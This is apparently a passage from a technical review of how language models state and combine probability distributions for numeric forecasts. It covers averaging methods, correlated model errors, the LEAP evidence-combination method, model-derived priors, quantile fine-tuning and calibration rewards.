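|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 100 | 15.6 | 75 to 125 |
| Averaging quantiles | 100 | 12 | 80 to 120 |
| Multiplying densities | 100 | 8.5 | 86 to 114 |

Averaging probabilities gives a variance equal to the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the centres, here 144 + 100 = 244. Averaging the quantiles of these two curves leaves out the second term, giving a variance of 144.

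With either kind of averaging, the combined CRPS is never worse than the average CRPS of the individual answers. The Brier score and the pinball loss are convex, so the loss of an average never exceeds the average of the losses. If the firm delivers 130 thousand, the two original forecasts score 33.2 and 13.7, an average of 23.5, while the averaged quantiles score 23.3 and the averaged probabilities 21.4. If it delivers 100 thousand, both originals score 5.9, the averaged quantiles 2.8 and the averaged probabilities 3.8. Averaging quantiles therefore does better when the outcome lies between the two centres, and averaging probabilities does better when it lies well outside them.

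The choice between averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities should depend on whether each answer already includes enough uncertainty. Suppose the errors of the two centres are independent and have a standard deviation of 12 thousand, as the forecasts state. The error of the averaged centre then has a standard deviation of only 8.5 thousand, so even averaging quantiles, which keeps the spread at 12 thousand, gives a distribution that is too wide. If the forecasts are overconfident and the standard deviation is really 24 thousand, the figure for the averaged centre is 17 thousand. Averaging quantiles still gives a spread of 12 thousand, while averaging probabilities typically gives about 21 thousand, which is a little too wide but closer. Since models were overconfident in most tests, averaging probabilities is the safer default.

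Averaging probabilities is also better than averaging quantiles when the runs describe different scenarios. Suppose one run predicts a strike and deliveries of about 50 thousand, and another predicts no strike and about 100 thousand. Averaging quantiles puts the centre at 75 thousand, to which both runs assign a low probability. Averaging probabilities keeps most of the probability near 50 thousand and 100 thousand.

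None of this helps much if all the answers share the same error. Zou and Liu (2026, *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*) asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how strongly several variables affect an outcome, such as the price of a house, and compared the answers with estimates from full datasets. The errors were almost the same from one answer to the next, even across rewordings and between the two models, with correlations mostly between 0.92 and 0.99. In a test with Flash-Lite, the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single one.

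With a correlation of 0.95 and real errors of 24 thousand, the two centres in the delivery example would typically differ by only about 8 thousand. Averaging probabilities would then give a spread of 12.6 thousand, but the correct spread is almost 24 thousand. Multiplying the densities of 20 answers would be far worse, shrinking the spread to 2.7 thousand. In a simulation with a shared error, Zou and Liu found that the coverage of 90% intervals built this way collapsed as the number of answers grew.

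The correlation may be lower for other questions, because much of the shared error had a specific cause. The models reported how each variable relates to the outcome by itself, but the regression coefficients measure its effect with the other variables held fixed. For example, a larger house usually sells for more partly because it has more bathrooms. When Zou and Liu removed this part of the error on Californian housing data, the correlation between models fell to between 0.09 and 0.78.

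### Judging each piece of evidence separately

Forecasting systems often gather articles and ask a model to read them all and write a forecast. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program to produce the forecast. The model receives a separate request for each article, containing only the question and that article, and reports what value the article points to and how strongly. The program converts the strength into a standard deviation. It also needs a prior, which is a distribution for the quantity before any of the articles are considered. The prior comes from past values if they exist, and otherwise from a request that contains no evidence.

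The program then combines the prior and the evidence with Bayes' rule. For a numeric question, leaving aside some extra weights in the published version, the final mean μ and standard deviation σ are

1/σ² = 1/σ₀² + Σ 1/σᵢ² and μ = σ² (μ₀/σ₀² + Σ μᵢ/σᵢ²),

where μ₀ and σ₀ describe the prior, and μᵢ and σᵢ describe the evidence from article *i*.

Suppose the firm's past deliveries give a prior of 100 thousand with a standard deviation of 20 thousand. An article about a supplier points to 90, with a standard deviation of 30, and port records point to 115, with a standard deviation of 15. Combining the three gives a mean of 106.9 thousand and a standard deviation of 11.1 thousand. Without the port records, the mean would be 96.9 thousand, so a user can see that they raised the forecast by 10 thousand. An explanation that a model writes alongside its own forecast can't be checked in this way.

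The formula assumes the articles are independent. If a second article repeats the port records and the program counts both, the standard deviation falls to 8.9 thousand without any new information. Chen and colleagues therefore ask the model to identify each article's source and keep only one article per source. If the prior comes from past data, the program also drops any value more than four of the prior's standard deviations from its mean. This catches unit errors, but it would also discard a correct report that a fire had cut the firm's deliveries to 10 thousand.

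Another weakness is that the final standard deviation in this formula doesn't depend on whether the articles agree. If the supplier article had pointed to 40 and the port records to 160, the standard deviation would still be 11.1 thousand.

Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with asking the same model for a forecast from all the evidence at once. On numeric questions, the CRPS, scaled to make questions comparable, improved for all five models, by less than 1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 8% for Grok 4.20 Fast, 34% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 71% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 96% for GPT-5.4-mini. The 96% gain suggests that a few very bad forecasts dominated GPT-5.4-mini's original average. Some of the benefit may come from LEAP's prior based on past data, which the single request didn't include.

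Further tests, scored mainly on questions with a fixed set of answers, help separate these causes. Giving the ordinary method the same prior improved its Brier score from 0.269 to 0.251, while simply averaging probabilities scored 0.239 and LEAP scored 0.206. So combining the evidence outside the model seems to help beyond the effect of the prior, at least for such questions. But LEAP needs the prior. When Chen and colleagues removed it, LEAP's overall score was slightly worse than the ordinary method's.

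### Using the distribution as a prior for real data

A model's distribution can also serve as a starting point that the user then corrects with real observations. In OpenEstimate, combining a model's distribution with five real observations usually beat using the observations alone. Zou and Liu give an exact condition for when this works. Suppose the model's central estimate is wrong by δ, its stated standard deviation is τ, and the user has *n* observations with a standard deviation of σ. Using the model's distribution lowers the expected squared error, or leaves it unchanged, if

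n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ².

An error in a model's central estimate can be harmless or harmful, depending on how much uncertainty the model states. Suppose a model estimates the average weight of American men at 190 pounds, with a standard deviation of 5 pounds for that estimate. The true average is 199, and individual weights have a standard deviation of 45. The model's distribution then helps until the user has weighed 65 men. If the model had stated a standard deviation of 2 pounds, its distribution would stop helping after 27. If it had stated 7 pounds, its distribution would help at every sample size, because the 9-pound error would be less than 1.41 times the stated standard deviation.

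This condition compares the model's prior with no prior. Capstick and colleagues compared it with a standard bell curve around zero, a somewhat harder test, and found that the model's prior usually helped. Zou and Liu compared it with the best of several standard priors centred on zero, some of which adapt their width to the data. They selected 18 public datasets by a fixed rule and gave each method 20 observations. Flash-Lite's prior clearly reduced the prediction error on six datasets, by 1.7% to 7.4%. It made little difference on eight and increased the error on four, by 9% to 57%. Two of those four were artificial datasets whose descriptions didn't match how the numbers had been generated.

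Memorised data can't explain all of the successes. Another test used New York house sales from May and June 2026, after the model's training data ended. The model's prior lowered the prediction error by 5.8% with 20 sales, but gave no advantage with 100. The advantage seems to come from general knowledge about what the variables mean. When Zou and Liu hid the variables' names, both models gave central estimates at or near zero.

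The stated spreads were unreliable here too, with 95% intervals that contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true effects. Zou and Liu therefore also tried keeping the model's central estimates and choosing the spread that made the observed data most probable. On an air-quality dataset, this reduced the harm from 17.5% to 4.3%. But on three datasets where the central estimates were good, the model's own spread did 0.5% to 2.5% better. The safest option was a mixture of the model's prior and a vague one, weighted by how well each fits the data. It never did more than 7.5% worse than the best choice on any of the external tests.

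### Training a model to give distributions

Vedula and colleagues replaced the part of Mistral-7B that produces token probabilities with one that outputs 200 quantiles directly, then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on products with known prices. On Amazon products, its median prediction missed the true price by 16.9% on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the prompted models, missed by 38.5% with 512 products and their prices in its prompt. The comparison covers only central estimates, so it doesn't show how much better the trained model's ranges were. The gain also required a lot of data. The full training set had 500,000 products, and after training on only 1,000, the error was 39.8%, about the same as Claude's.

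Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, compared their model's whole distributions with those of a prompted model. They gave each of 99 quantiles its own token at the end of the input, so that the model could use different clues for p10 and p90. They also added eight similar solved cases to the input, each with its own distribution. One task was to predict how long answers take to arrive on the programming site Stack Overflow. Each question had several answers, so the target was the distribution of their waiting times.

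| Model | Eight solved cases | Average error across nine quantiles | CRPS skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, earlier design | No | 267% | 0.067 |
| Qwen3-4B, earlier design | Yes | 99% | 0.300 |
| Qwen3-4B, quantile tokens | Yes | 84% | 0.338 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | Yes | 145% | 0.328 |

Training clearly improved the individual quantiles, especially the upper ones, which Claude tended to set too low. But training gave only a small advantage in CRPS, and Vedula and colleagues' earlier design did worse than Claude. The new tokens made much less difference than the solved cases, which anyone can put in a prompt without access to the model's weights.

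Zhu and colleagues also favour training losses that give narrow intervals, but narrowness alone isn't evidence of quality. On Airbnb prices, training with the pinball loss gave better CRPS skill than the loss they chose (0.53 against 0.47), but its 95% intervals were about 40 times as wide, which they consider impractical. They don't measure coverage, so it's unclear whether the narrow intervals contain the truth often enough.

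Many real records don't give an exact number. A firm may report "more than 100 thousand" or round to the nearest five thousand, and a program that runs too long may be stopped before it finishes. Yan and colleagues train on such records by adding up the model's probability for every value the record allows, using the digit-by-digit method described earlier. For "more than 100 thousand", the loss is −ln P(Y > 100), with Y in thousands. This loss depends only on the total probability above 100 thousand, not on how it is spread over those values.

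Yan and colleagues tested their method on the running times of programs for graphics processors, with 45% of the training times cut off by artificial time limits. Training on both the incomplete and exact records gave a CRPS 6.8% better than training only on the exact ones. Replacing each incomplete record with a single representative number did worse than discarding it, because the model learned to predict the replacements. They compared their method with other kinds of training, so these results don't show how much it improves on prompting.

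With exact records, training directly on the CRPS gave a slightly worse CRPS on new cases than ordinary training on the log score, 0.2197 compared with 0.2165. So a user who will judge a model by its CRPS doesn't have to train it on that score.

### Rewarding calibrated answers

Fine-tuning of this kind predicts the number directly, without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning can train the reasoning as well, because it lets the model write a full answer and then rewards it according to the result. Rewarding only correct answers gives a model no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state an answer and a probability *q* that it was right, and used the reward

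R = c − (q − c)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the best report is q = p, and the expected reward is then p². The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and an honest probability.

The log score wouldn't work in the same place. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of zero would have a reward of 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers like this.

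On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, this reward reduced the gap between stated confidence and accuracy to 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.53 from prompting the untrained model. Accuracy was almost the same after both kinds of training (62% and 63%). *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to several answers, each with its own probability, such as tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The result is a distribution over separate answers that have no order or distance between them.

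Khan and colleagues used eight ordered ranges of speedup, which come closer to a continuous quantity. They rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for choosing the correct range and added a second reward for its probabilities, based on either the Brier score or the CRPS. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy, initially 0.441, fell by 0.106 with the Brier score and by 0.025 with the CRPS. However, the average numerical error, initially 0.643, rose by 0.130 with the Brier score and by 0.100 with the CRPS. The reward for choosing the correct range may have caused this, because it teaches the model to name the most likely range, whereas naming the median range would minimise the average error. Training on that reward alone also raised the error, by 0.118. Training on the CRPS alone would test this explanation.
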